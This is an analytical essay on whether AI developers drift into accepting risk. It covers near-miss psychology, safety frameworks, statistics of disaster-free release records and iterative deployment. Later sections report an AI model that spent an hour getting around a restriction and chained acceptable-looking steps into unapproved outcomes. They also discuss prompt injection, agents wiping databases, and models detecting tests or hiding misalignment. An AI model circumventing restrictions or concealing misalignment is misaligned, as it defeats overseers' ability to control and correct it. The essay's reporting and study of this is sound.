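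In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose mission ended in success, a near miss or a failure. They gave similar ratings after a near miss and a success, and significantly different ones after a failure. The manager's decisions were the same, according to Dillon and Tinsley's summary in *Management Insights* (2008), but people judged the manager more favorably, and as more deserving of promotion, when luck had prevented the failure. An organization that rewards managers this way gives them little reason to investigate a near miss.

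In a second set of studies, participants who had information about earlier near misses were more likely to choose a risky option than participants who had none, because the situation felt less dangerous to them. Dillon and Tinsley found that calibrated learning, which means changing a precaution by the amount that new evidence about the danger warrants, did not fully explain the results. If a system survives a hazard several times, the hazard may be smaller than people thought, but participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suggest that the feeling comes from quick association and the estimate from deliberate reasoning.

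This experiment provides direct evidence for one part of the theory of drift, without relying on hindsight after a disaster. It does not establish the whole theory, because participants made individual choices, while an organization drifts over years and has reviewers, records and people whose job is to object. Some participants were NASA staff, which strengthens the evidence somewhat because it suggests that experience with risky technology does not remove the effect.

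The way people describe a near miss also affects how careful they are afterward. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin distinguish two kinds, according to an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety professionals. A near miss is "resilient" if people learn that good precautions prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" if they learn that luck did. Hearing the resilient version substantially reduces people's precautions, while hearing the vulnerable version does not. SecureBio's result could be described either way, as evidence that the classifiers worked or as evidence that almost nothing else kept a user from getting the forbidden help.

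Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed than the AIHA article suggests when it calls the research on how people see near misses "unequivocal". In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first, Bertha, struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no sign that this false alarm had made people less willing to evacuate for the second, Fran.

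### Success and failure in rocket launches

Another way to avoid hindsight bias is to study long-term records of whole industries, which include the organizations that did well. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) examined how organizations' past successes and failures each related to their later performance in the global orbital launch industry from 1957 to 2004. They found that organizations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly.

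This fits the idea that a long run of success leaves an organization poorly prepared, but it is weaker evidence for drift. Starbuck and Milliken's theory requires that success make an organization less safe, not just that the organization learn little from it. Launch companies also had many failures to learn from, most of them without deaths. A company trying to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases to learn from.

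*The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a later paper that discusses Madsen and Desai's result, also raises a statistical problem. It tests the field's standard method on simulated data in which no learning takes place, and the method still produces strong, statistically significant signs of learning.

A simple case shows one way this can happen. Suppose that many companies each launch two rockets, every launch has a 50% chance of success, and nobody learns anything. Among companies whose first launch failed, about half succeed the second time, so a researcher comparing results before and after a failure would see the success rate rise from zero to about 50%. The improvement looks like learning, but chance alone produced it. The critique also applied improved methods to data on liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. Madsen and Desai's study avoids choosing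 cases because they ended in disaster, but its main finding is less secure than its decades of data suggest.

### Adaptation that keeps a system safe

A further objection is that departures from procedure often make a system safer, and neither the experiments nor the launch records answer it. Written procedures are incomplete, and people who adapt them may be correcting mistakes. Rasmussen notes that even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, and he considers their violations quite rational given their workload and time limits. A 1989 World Bank workshop discussed "high reliability organizations", described as having adapted to work efficiently and safely close to the limit. On a chart of Rasmussen's space, such an organization could be in the same place as one about to have an accident.

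Rasmussen thinks working close to a known limit may be safer than requiring a very wide margin, because people under pressure wear down a wide margin unpredictably. Adding to the margin may not help for long either, since people tend to adapt to the extra protection. Rasmussen recommends finding out where the limit is, making it visible to the people doing the work, and letting them practice staying inside it.

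The pump company could do this for the price of some bearings. A frontier developer can measure some of its defenses in a similar way, as SecureBio did by switching the classifiers off. But the developer cannot let a model cause a catastrophe to find out how much margin there was, so for the most serious dangers it has to estimate the limit from indirect evidence.

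## What an AI developer could be deviating from

A critic who says that an organization has normalized deviance has to name the standard it departed from. NASA had a written standard, since the design of the shuttle's boosters allowed no O-ring erosion. Frontier AI has no mature standard of this kind, because developers train a model instead of designing its behavior part by part, and they mostly write their own rules for releasing it.

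Critics can compare a developer's conduct with its earlier promises, its earlier practice, the standards of other hazardous industries, or the precautions that the danger of its current model requires. The choice of baseline matters because the same decision can depart from one and meet another.

### Earlier promises

A developer deviates from its published commitments when it breaks or weakens one. xAI may have done both in the summer of 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. In August it published a final framework without the specific capability thresholds in its earlier draft, some of which Grok 4 had exceeded on cybersecurity tests. But xAI had written that the draft would apply to models not yet in development,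 and it is unclear whether those included Grok 4.

It can also be unclear whether a published policy is a promise. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but conceded that readers could easily have taken it as binding. A critic commented on the post that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that it was binding. Karnofsky answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. METR had noted that developers might update their policies as they learned more. If Karnofsky is right, the revision could have lowered a standard without breaking a promise.

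A strict promise can also give a company a reason to hide the facts that would trigger it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how Anthropic's old policy created this problem. Declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold could require very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A developer in that position could appear to keep every commitment by being slow to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

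### Earlier practice

A developer's past practice may be a more informative baseline than what it writes. By that standard, a developer deviates if it tests less thoroughly or accepts weaker safeguards than it used to, even if it never promised to maintain its earlier practice.

Outsiders often cannot tell what a developer's earlier practice was. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave without a fixed list of dangers to look for. Stelling and colleagues were unsure how to treat such a practice if the company's current framework does not mention it, since the 2022 research might describe an experiment that Anthropic later stopped rather than a safety routine that it abandoned.

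Earlier practice may also have been too lax. In *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out in hospitals* (2022), a staff member recalls a clinician who had found the hospital's process for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than elsewhere. The clinician said that after a while people there just accept it. Comparing the hospital with its own previous year would have shown no change. AI developers are especially exposed to this problem because, as Barkett and colleagues argue, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline where no mature standard exists. Early practice could also have been stricter than the danger warranted.

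### The standards of other industries

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power provide a baseline that AI companies did not write. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from such industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff independent of a decision check how the company made it.

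No developer has ever met this standard, so none has drifted away from it. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored documents, so a company with careful staff but little detail in its written policy would score badly.

Some of the older industries' methods would be easier to adopt than others. A hypothetical company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 75% on governance, which covers matters such as audits and risk committees, but only 39% on risk analysis. The medians are 20% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but most developers have not adopted them, whereas good methods of analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. A missing audit is therefore better evidence of negligence than a missing risk estimate.

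This baseline can also be too lenient. Older industries improved their rules after accidents they survived, but Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible. A developer that relied on learning from accidents, as aviation has, might cause such a harm before it had improved its rules.

### What the present model requires

The most important baseline for safety is the level of protection that the current model needs. A developer can fall below it by keeping the same safeguards while its models become more dangerous.

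Anthropic's 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it believes the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low. According to Williams and Freund, security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model appears only on the industry list. They also report that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The revision therefore weakened an earlier promise but not current practice, and it left Anthropic committed to less than it thinks the danger will require of the industry.

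Nobody knows how to determine which safeguards a model requires. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found no clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or working out which safeguards would achieve it. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Critics and developers can both claim that the level of danger supports their position, but neither can easily prove it.

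Some companies also measure the danger of a model against their competitors' models. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes frameworks that let a developer lower its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that a malicious user could go to the rival instead. Suppose two developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one cuts its rate to 90%. The other can then do the same and say it has added little risk, even though twice as many dangerous requests now succeed as before.

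### Frameworks that may never have been adequate

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer reject the developers' own frameworks as a baseline. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, they reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They argue that a company should estimate the total risk it imposes on society and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. None of the five frameworks stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk.

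Their main objection is that the frameworks deal with dangers someone has already thought of. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where a person needs to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they cannot detect. Most frameworks attempt the first and largely omit the last. Several also treat a model's test result as its actual ability, although a test shows only that the model can do at least that much, and users may later get more out of it with better tools or further training.

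Collman and colleagues contrast this with mature industries, which assume that they have missed something important. They cite NASA, which frequently publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. A number alone is not enough, since NASA's managers gave a far lower chance of a shuttle disaster than working engineers did. But Feynman could expose that disagreement only because both groups had given numbers. Collman and colleagues want AI developers to publish estimates so that others can challenge them in the same way.

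They believe that AI research is very likely to lead to human extinction, but their criticism of the frameworks does not depend on that belief. Part of that criticism is now out of date, because Anthropic's newer Risk Reports assess the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund consider this a real gain in transparency, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

If the frameworks were inadequate from the start, a developer could keep every promise in them and still be unsafe. "Normalization of deviance" would then misdescribe its main problem, because the company would have had no adequate standard to deviate from. It could still make matters worse by weakening its framework. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic's original policy included a promise, found in no other framework, to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic later removed that promise.

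### A clearer standard in product security

AI products often break an established rule of software security, which is to treat a language model's output as untrusted and check it before a system acts on it. The rule matters because models make mistakes and because attackers can manipulate them through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), an essay on the blog Embrace The Red, the AI security writer Johann Rehberger argues that companies increasingly skip these checks, or human review, because "it worked last time," and that temporary shortcuts then become normal practice.

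The programmer Simon Willison shared the essay and asked in a 2025 post whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines. Rehberger pointed to smaller harms that had already occurred, such as AI agents formatting hard drives or wiping a production database.

This is close to Vaughan's original idea, since there is a known rule, a visible departure from it and a run of apparent successes that makes the departure feel safe. But Rehberger writes about companies that trust unreliable models in their products. A frontier developer may do this too when it sells an agent that can act on a customer's computer, but carelessness there would not show that it had lowered its standard for deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

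### Four mechanisms at AI developers

Barkett and colleagues make the broader claim in a September 2026 paper. They identify four mechanisms behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, and they argue that all four are present at AI developers.

Production pressure is the influence of schedules, rivals and revenue on safety decisions. Barkett and colleagues point to competition among a few leading companies and to rivalry between the United States and China, and this pressure is hard to dispute. They give thin evidence for their further claim that it has reversed the burden of proof, so that people who urge caution must now show that a model is dangerous, just as Thiokol's engineers had to show, the night before Challenger's launch, that launching was unsafe. Three of the four works they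 cite for this claim appeared between 2014 and 2018, before any AI company had a safety framework. OpenAI also did the opposite in August 2026, when it paused work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger.

The next mechanism is false assurance from success, in which developers treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. They cite the intrusion at Hugging Face as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The intrusion does show this, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had become complacent about what its models could do, because the company responded by pausing some training and tightening its controls.

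The third mechanism is the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to handling small faults informally, and safety information never reached the people with the authority and knowledge to use it. Barkett and colleagues find a similar pattern in the resignations of safety researchers who said their companies put products first. Those resignations fit the theory imperfectly, because a researcher who leaves after losing an argument with management has at least been heard. Anonymous testimony from late 2026 fits better. According to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026), at least 24 sources told the news site Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models, and some said executives were out of touch with the scale of the risk. This testimony does not establish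 where in the companies the warnings stopped.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. AI companies likewise write their own frameworks, run most of the tests and enforce the results. But "erosion" implies that stronger oversight once existed, and Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance embryonic. Oversight has grown in some ways, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. However, an industry body to test models before release was still only under discussion in September 2026, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

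Barkett and colleagues conclude from these premises that AI developers are structurally predisposed to drift toward failure. NASA drifted despite mature procedures, and Boeing despite five decades of experience with the 737. AI companies are younger, their technology is harder to understand, and they face all four mechanisms at once. More safety paperwork may not help, because a company can complete every process and still make the wrong decision.

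### What the argument leaves open

The premises describe conditions in which drift is likely, but a company can face them without drifting. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "consistency is not proof." They accept that the resignations and rewritten policies would also be expected from organizations learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety information or competitive events.

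Barkett and colleagues also admit that the comparison with physical engineering is imperfect. Engineers could take out an O-ring and measure the erosion, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is an anomaly. The researchers think this makes the situation more worrying, because people can't correct problems they don't see. This uncertainty also makes the theory harder to test, because critics need to measure an anomaly to show that a company has come to tolerate more of it.

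Another limit is that AI developers are much more aware of the danger than NASA was. They employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own models could go wrong. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not prevent normalization if the organization's structure stays the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

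This awareness is a bigger problem for their argument than they acknowledge. In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers launched because they had come to believe the risk was acceptable. An executive who publicly calls the pace of development dangerous and continues anyway has not come to see it as normal. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause commitment was that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. That is a decision to knowingly accept a risk because of what rivals might do, and it could use up a safety margin just as normalization can.

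People can fear a technology and still get used to a particular fault in it. NASA's managers knew spaceflight was dangerous but accepted the damaged O-rings anyway. Normalization of deviance therefore more plausibly explains how a developer treats a specific warning sign or test than why the whole industry keeps going.

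## What a record without disaster shows, and what it does not

A developer that wants to relax a particular test or safeguard can make a reasonable argument from its record:

1. The precaution rested on an estimate of how dangerous the models were.
2. Each release tested that estimate, because a dangerous model might have caused a disaster.
3. No disaster followed.
4. The precaution is costly, because it delays releases, blocks legitimate work or takes up researchers' time.
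5. The developer should therefore relax it.

A record without disaster is some evidence that a technology is safe, though it can't prove it. If a disaster would have been a reason to raise the estimate of danger, its absence must be a reason to lower it, at least a little. Someone who raises the estimate after bad news but never lowers it after good news will end up too afraid, whatever the facts are. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it "logically invalid" to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Under some simple assumptions, it is possible to calculate how strong that evidence is. The harder questions are how far the estimate should fall and whether that is far enough to justify dropping a precaution.

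### How much 30 clean releases show

After n independent trials without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have never had a disastrous complication in a procedure and might conclude that they never will.

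The rule follows from a short calculation. If each release has a probability p of causing a disaster, the chance of n releases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 30 releases without a disaster, the upper limit on the risk of disaster is about 10% per release. The actual risk could be that high or lower. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a developer would need 3,000 such releases, which would take more than 170 years at one every three weeks. NASA's management put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, but the 24 flights without a loss before Challenger were compatible with a risk of up to about 12%.

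The rule ignores what a developer knew before its first release. Bayes' theorem, which gives how much new evidence should change a belief, can include that knowledge. Suppose the chance of disaster per release is either 0.1% or 5%, and the two seem equally likely at first. The chance of 30 releases without a disaster is 97% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher rate. The record therefore favors the lower rate by about 4.5 to 1, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 18%.

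The chance of at least one disaster in the next 30 releases is still about 17%. Most of that comes from the 18% chance that the higher rate is correct, in which case a disaster is more likely than not.

| Clean releases so far | Probability that the rate is 5% | Chance of a disaster in the next 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 38% | 31% |
| 30 | 18% | 17% |
| 60 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3% |

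So the developer has learned something substantial, but 17% is a very high chance of a catastrophe. The result also depends on the starting assumptions. Someone who started out 90% confident in the higher rate would still be 67% confident after 30 clean releases. The record is also little help in distinguishing between small risks. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 1%, 30 clean releases would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 43%.

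A developer might count each query as a trial instead of each release, since people send a popular model billions of queries. This makes the rate of disaster look lower, but it doesn't make an equally long future any safer. After a billion queries without a disaster, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three disasters per billion queries. That is a tiny risk per query, but at that rate the next billion queries would cause three disasters on average.

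### What breaks the calculation

These figures assume that the releases are independent, and many are not. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, so the two may share hidden flaws. If 30 releases are six groups of five near-copies, and each group counts as one trial, the probability that the rate is 5% falls only to 43%, not 18%.

The figures also hold only if a developer would know about any disaster by now. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked when a study reports no harm, and how many patients they followed for how long. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon might not use it for years, and a thief who copies a model might leave no trace. Developers release models every few weeks, so the latest ones in any record have had little time to cause harm.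 If only half of all disasters had come to light so far, the probability of the 5% rate would be 32% after 30 releases with no known disaster.

A more serious problem for the argument is that the precaution may have produced the good record. If a safeguard prevents 98% of the disasters that would otherwise happen, a disaster rate of 0.1% with it means a rate of 5% without it. A developer could be certain of the 0.1% rate, remove the safeguard because of it, and end up with the 5% rate. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how different a model can be without one of its defenses, so releases with the classifiers on are poor evidence about what would happen with them off.

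Counting only disasters also means counting narrow escapes as successes, as participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments tended to do. Before Challenger, the shuttle's failure rate was zero, which gave no warning of danger. There was a warning in the field joints, which had damage or signs of heat on about 30% of inspected flights.

A list of AI catastrophes would leave out the intrusion at Hugging Face. A developer that counts such failures separately can learn from them without waiting for a disaster.

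### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers met the same problem when they began using software to control aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show, before a program went into service, that it met such a requirement.

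They considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and a tester who knows nothing else about it. If its failure rate is constant, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and only a 9% chance of another 10,000. For even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the program would first need to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take a single machine about 114,000 years.

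Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, leaving the rarer ones. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, engineers needed almost 12 times as much testing to make the average time between failures about 3.6 times as long. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a long history of repairs does not guarantee that a system is still improving.

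A developer might instead rely on the past success of its methods. If a method has produced a safe system n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 30 successes that is 31/32, or about a 3% chance of failure. Even this estimate assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

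Only strong evidence from other sources can supply the confidence in safety that a record without disaster does not. Bridge builders have such evidence because their theories are well tested and they can make a structure stronger than it needs to be. Software offers less of it, because software often fails on an unusual combination of inputs rather than from too much load. Machine learning reduces this evidence further by undermining the established methods of checking conventional software, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022).

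Outside evidence can reduce the number of miles a driverless car must travel without a fatality to demonstrate its safety. One analysis that Bishop and colleagues cite found that a car would need 275 million such miles to give 95% confidence that it was as safe as the average American driver. If engineers already had good grounds to be 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the average driver, 69 million miles would be enough.

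Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the tests themselves then mattered more. AI developers face this problem acutely, because their models often detect that they are being tested. Littlewood and Strigini also argue that if nobody can show that a system meets a strict requirement, lowering the requirement is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical finding.

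### A sound way to relax with experience

Experience can still sometimes justify doing more. Aircraft makers might fly a new type only 1,000 times before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights by the time of *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). The paper argues that regulators at first need only enough evidence for six months of flying with a few aircraft, not for all the flights that will follow. Experience from those six months then supports the next six with more aircraft.

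Bishop and colleagues calculate how much future operation this reasoning can support. If engineers have good grounds, before a system enters service, to be 92% confident that it has no dangerous design fault, then a period without accidents supports 95% confidence that about five times as much future operation will also be free of accidents. If they start out only 82% confident, it supports that confidence for only as much future operation as they have already seen.

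Growth uses up this allowance quickly. If a fleet starts from nothing and grows at a steady rate, it completes another five times as much operation in only about 1.45 times the time it has already been running. One safe year therefore justifies roughly another year and a half, not five years. A developer gaining users quickly is in a similar position, because a year of safe use by a small group may cover only a few weeks of use by a large one.

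The method also requires the system and its use to stay much the same. When conditions change, the old evidence still counts, but only to a limited extent. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 clean runs in a vehicle's old setting raised confidence in its safety in a new one from 84% to about 90%, and further runs there would have added little. AI developers change their models, safeguards and users together, and they have no agreed way to calculate such a figure in the first place. They can still follow the general approach by expanding access in stages and treating each stage as evidence only for the next.

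### From tests to deployment

A developer can learn about some dangers without waiting for a disaster by measuring how often a model produces harmful output. But safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day, so a harmful response that never appears in testing may appear often in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare harmful responses from small tests. A model's answers vary, so a query that it refuses once may succeed on another try. They therefore estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, instead of only recording whether the model refused once. They then used the ten highest probabilities in the test to extrapolate how high the highest would be in a much larger set of queries.

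An invented example shows the pattern they found. Suppose the worst query in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and the worst in 1,000 gets one once in 1,000 tries (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If that continues with each tenfold increase in queries, the rate is 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 2% for the worst in 100,000. Testers who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen nothing wrong.

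The researchers checked the method on several Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a behavior that may not have appeared in the test, but a tenfold error could easily change a decision about release. In their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time.

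Jones and colleagues made no forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. A forecast from ordinary queries could miss an attack nobody had thought of when the developer ran the test.

Newer methods address parts of this problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model gives rare harmful answers by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of it, then correcting for how much less likely the real model is to give them. This method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 samples. OpenAI has begun to run new models on realistic conversations before release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), this predicted misbehavior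 in its GPT-5 series much better than its existing tests did, and the models were far less likely to recognize that they were being tested. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that simulating deployment also becomes less precise when the behavior is rare enough.

These methods give a developer better evidence than a count of uneventful releases, because they measure something that happens often enough to study. They do not show how often a harmful answer would lead to a catastrophe, which depends on who receives it and what else that person can do.

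### How the size of the harm changes the decision

Deciding whether to relax a precaution requires more than a correct estimate of the probability of disaster. The decision also depends on how bad the disaster would be, how much the precaution reduces the chance of it, and what the developer gives up by keeping the precaution.

The developer that thought rates of 0.1% and 5% equally likely estimated the average risk at 2.55% per release at first and about 1% after 30 clean releases. If a precaution already in place costs $1 million per release and removing it would double the risk, it is initially worth its cost when a disaster would do more than about $39 million of damage. After the 30 clean releases, that threshold rises to about $101 million.

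If the possible disaster would cost $50 million, the developer should now drop the precaution. If it would cost $10 billion, the developer should keep the precaution despite the same good record, because spending $1 million per release still prevents an expected loss of about $99 million.

Collman and colleagues argue that frontier AI is unusual because nobody can put an upper limit on the harm it could do, whereas a collapsing bridge can kill many people but not a billion. They point out that industries with more to lose generally adopt stricter standards, and that a nuclear plant needs enough backup systems to survive several unprecedented failures at once. On this view, a developer should need much more than a few dozen releases without incident before it relaxes a precaution against the worst outcomes.

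However, if the possible harm has no limit, this argument can make almost any precaution seem worthwhile, even one with little effect. Precautions can also do serious harm, such as slowing medical research or weakening the tools people use to defend computer systems. So a developer also has to estimate how much protection each precaution provides, which it can often measure by testing the model with the precaution on and off. If a filter blocks thousands of harmless biology questions and almost no dangerous ones, that is a good reason to change it, even if the company has never released a model before.

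## Whether safe releases of weaker models justify less caution with stronger ones

A developer's safety record comes from models it has already released, but its next release decision usually concerns a more capable one. Nearly all of that record may apply to the new model if it closely resembles the old ones, but almost none may apply if it differs in a way that matters for safety.

### The argument for iterative deployment

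OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, argues for relying on experience. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any cognitive task about as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, a developer can only practice for the leap by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It releases models to learn from their use, a practice it calls iterative deployment.

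If capability grows in small steps, the problems of each new model should be mostly familiar. Release also gives a developer information it can't get in a laboratory, such as how people try to misuse a model. Meanwhile, the developer can improve its alignment and monitoring methods.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, offers evidence of such improvement. Early in 2025, Leike was worried enough about deception and cheating in the newest models to write an internal memo. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says the memo "didn't age well". Anthropic runs automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better in these audits than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the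 same time. Leike was most encouraged that simple changes to training had worked so well, and expects that developers can adapt their safeguards gradually as models improve.

OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems. Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Nobody has worked out how to align a model whose work humans cannot understand.

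Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the company's post for a different reason. He thought it subtly favored releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company can admit that its evidence is not definitive and still put the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop. The argument for iterative deployment, for example, did not require OpenAI to pause work on Astra in August 2026.

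### A model that did not give up

A few weeks before that pause, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a case in which the company's experience with weaker models had been a poor guide. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to a model that could work on a single problem for very long periods, and they saw failures that the existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction and went back to the user. The new one often kept trying, and in one case spent an hour finding a way around it. It could also take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved.

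OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that tracks the model's whole sequence of actions. Staff then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In the several weeks after it restored limited access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

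OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It does support releasing a model in stages, since a small, monitored group found the problem before many people had access. But it also shows why a developer shouldn't be quick to relax its precautions for a new model just because earlier ones behaved well. The earlier models had stayed within their restrictions partly because they gave up easily, a weakness the company was working to remove.

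### How steady progress can bring a sudden danger

A danger can appear quickly even when capability grows smoothly. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a model must get each one right on the first try. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time will complete the attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step, it will complete the attack in about 1 in 87 attempts, and at 90%, in about 1 in 8.

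Someone who watched the first model make 100 attempts would probably see no successes and might decide the attack was beyond such models. After two modest improvements, the attack would be a practical threat. Measuring how often the model got each step right would have given much better warning than counting completed attacks. So gradual progress helps developers only if they measure the abilities that lead up to a disaster as well as the disasters themselves.

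Some records of safe releases include no model as capable as the new one. Astra was OpenAI's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the company's earlier releases could not show what people would do with a model at that level.

### Problems that current models have not posed

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agrees with Leike that most current models are "pretty well aligned". But he argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers have mostly dealt with the easy version of the problem, in which a person can read what a model did and see that it was wrong. The developer can then correct the training and try again. That stops working when a model's actions are too complex for people to judge. The misaligned models that researchers have found so far were also easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad reasoning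 or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. More capable models may hide their misalignment better.

Hubinger's own estimates are a good example of calibrated learning. In early 2024, Hubinger described three ways in which training might produce a misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
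|---|---|---|
| Training a large model to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the greatest concern, and largely untested |

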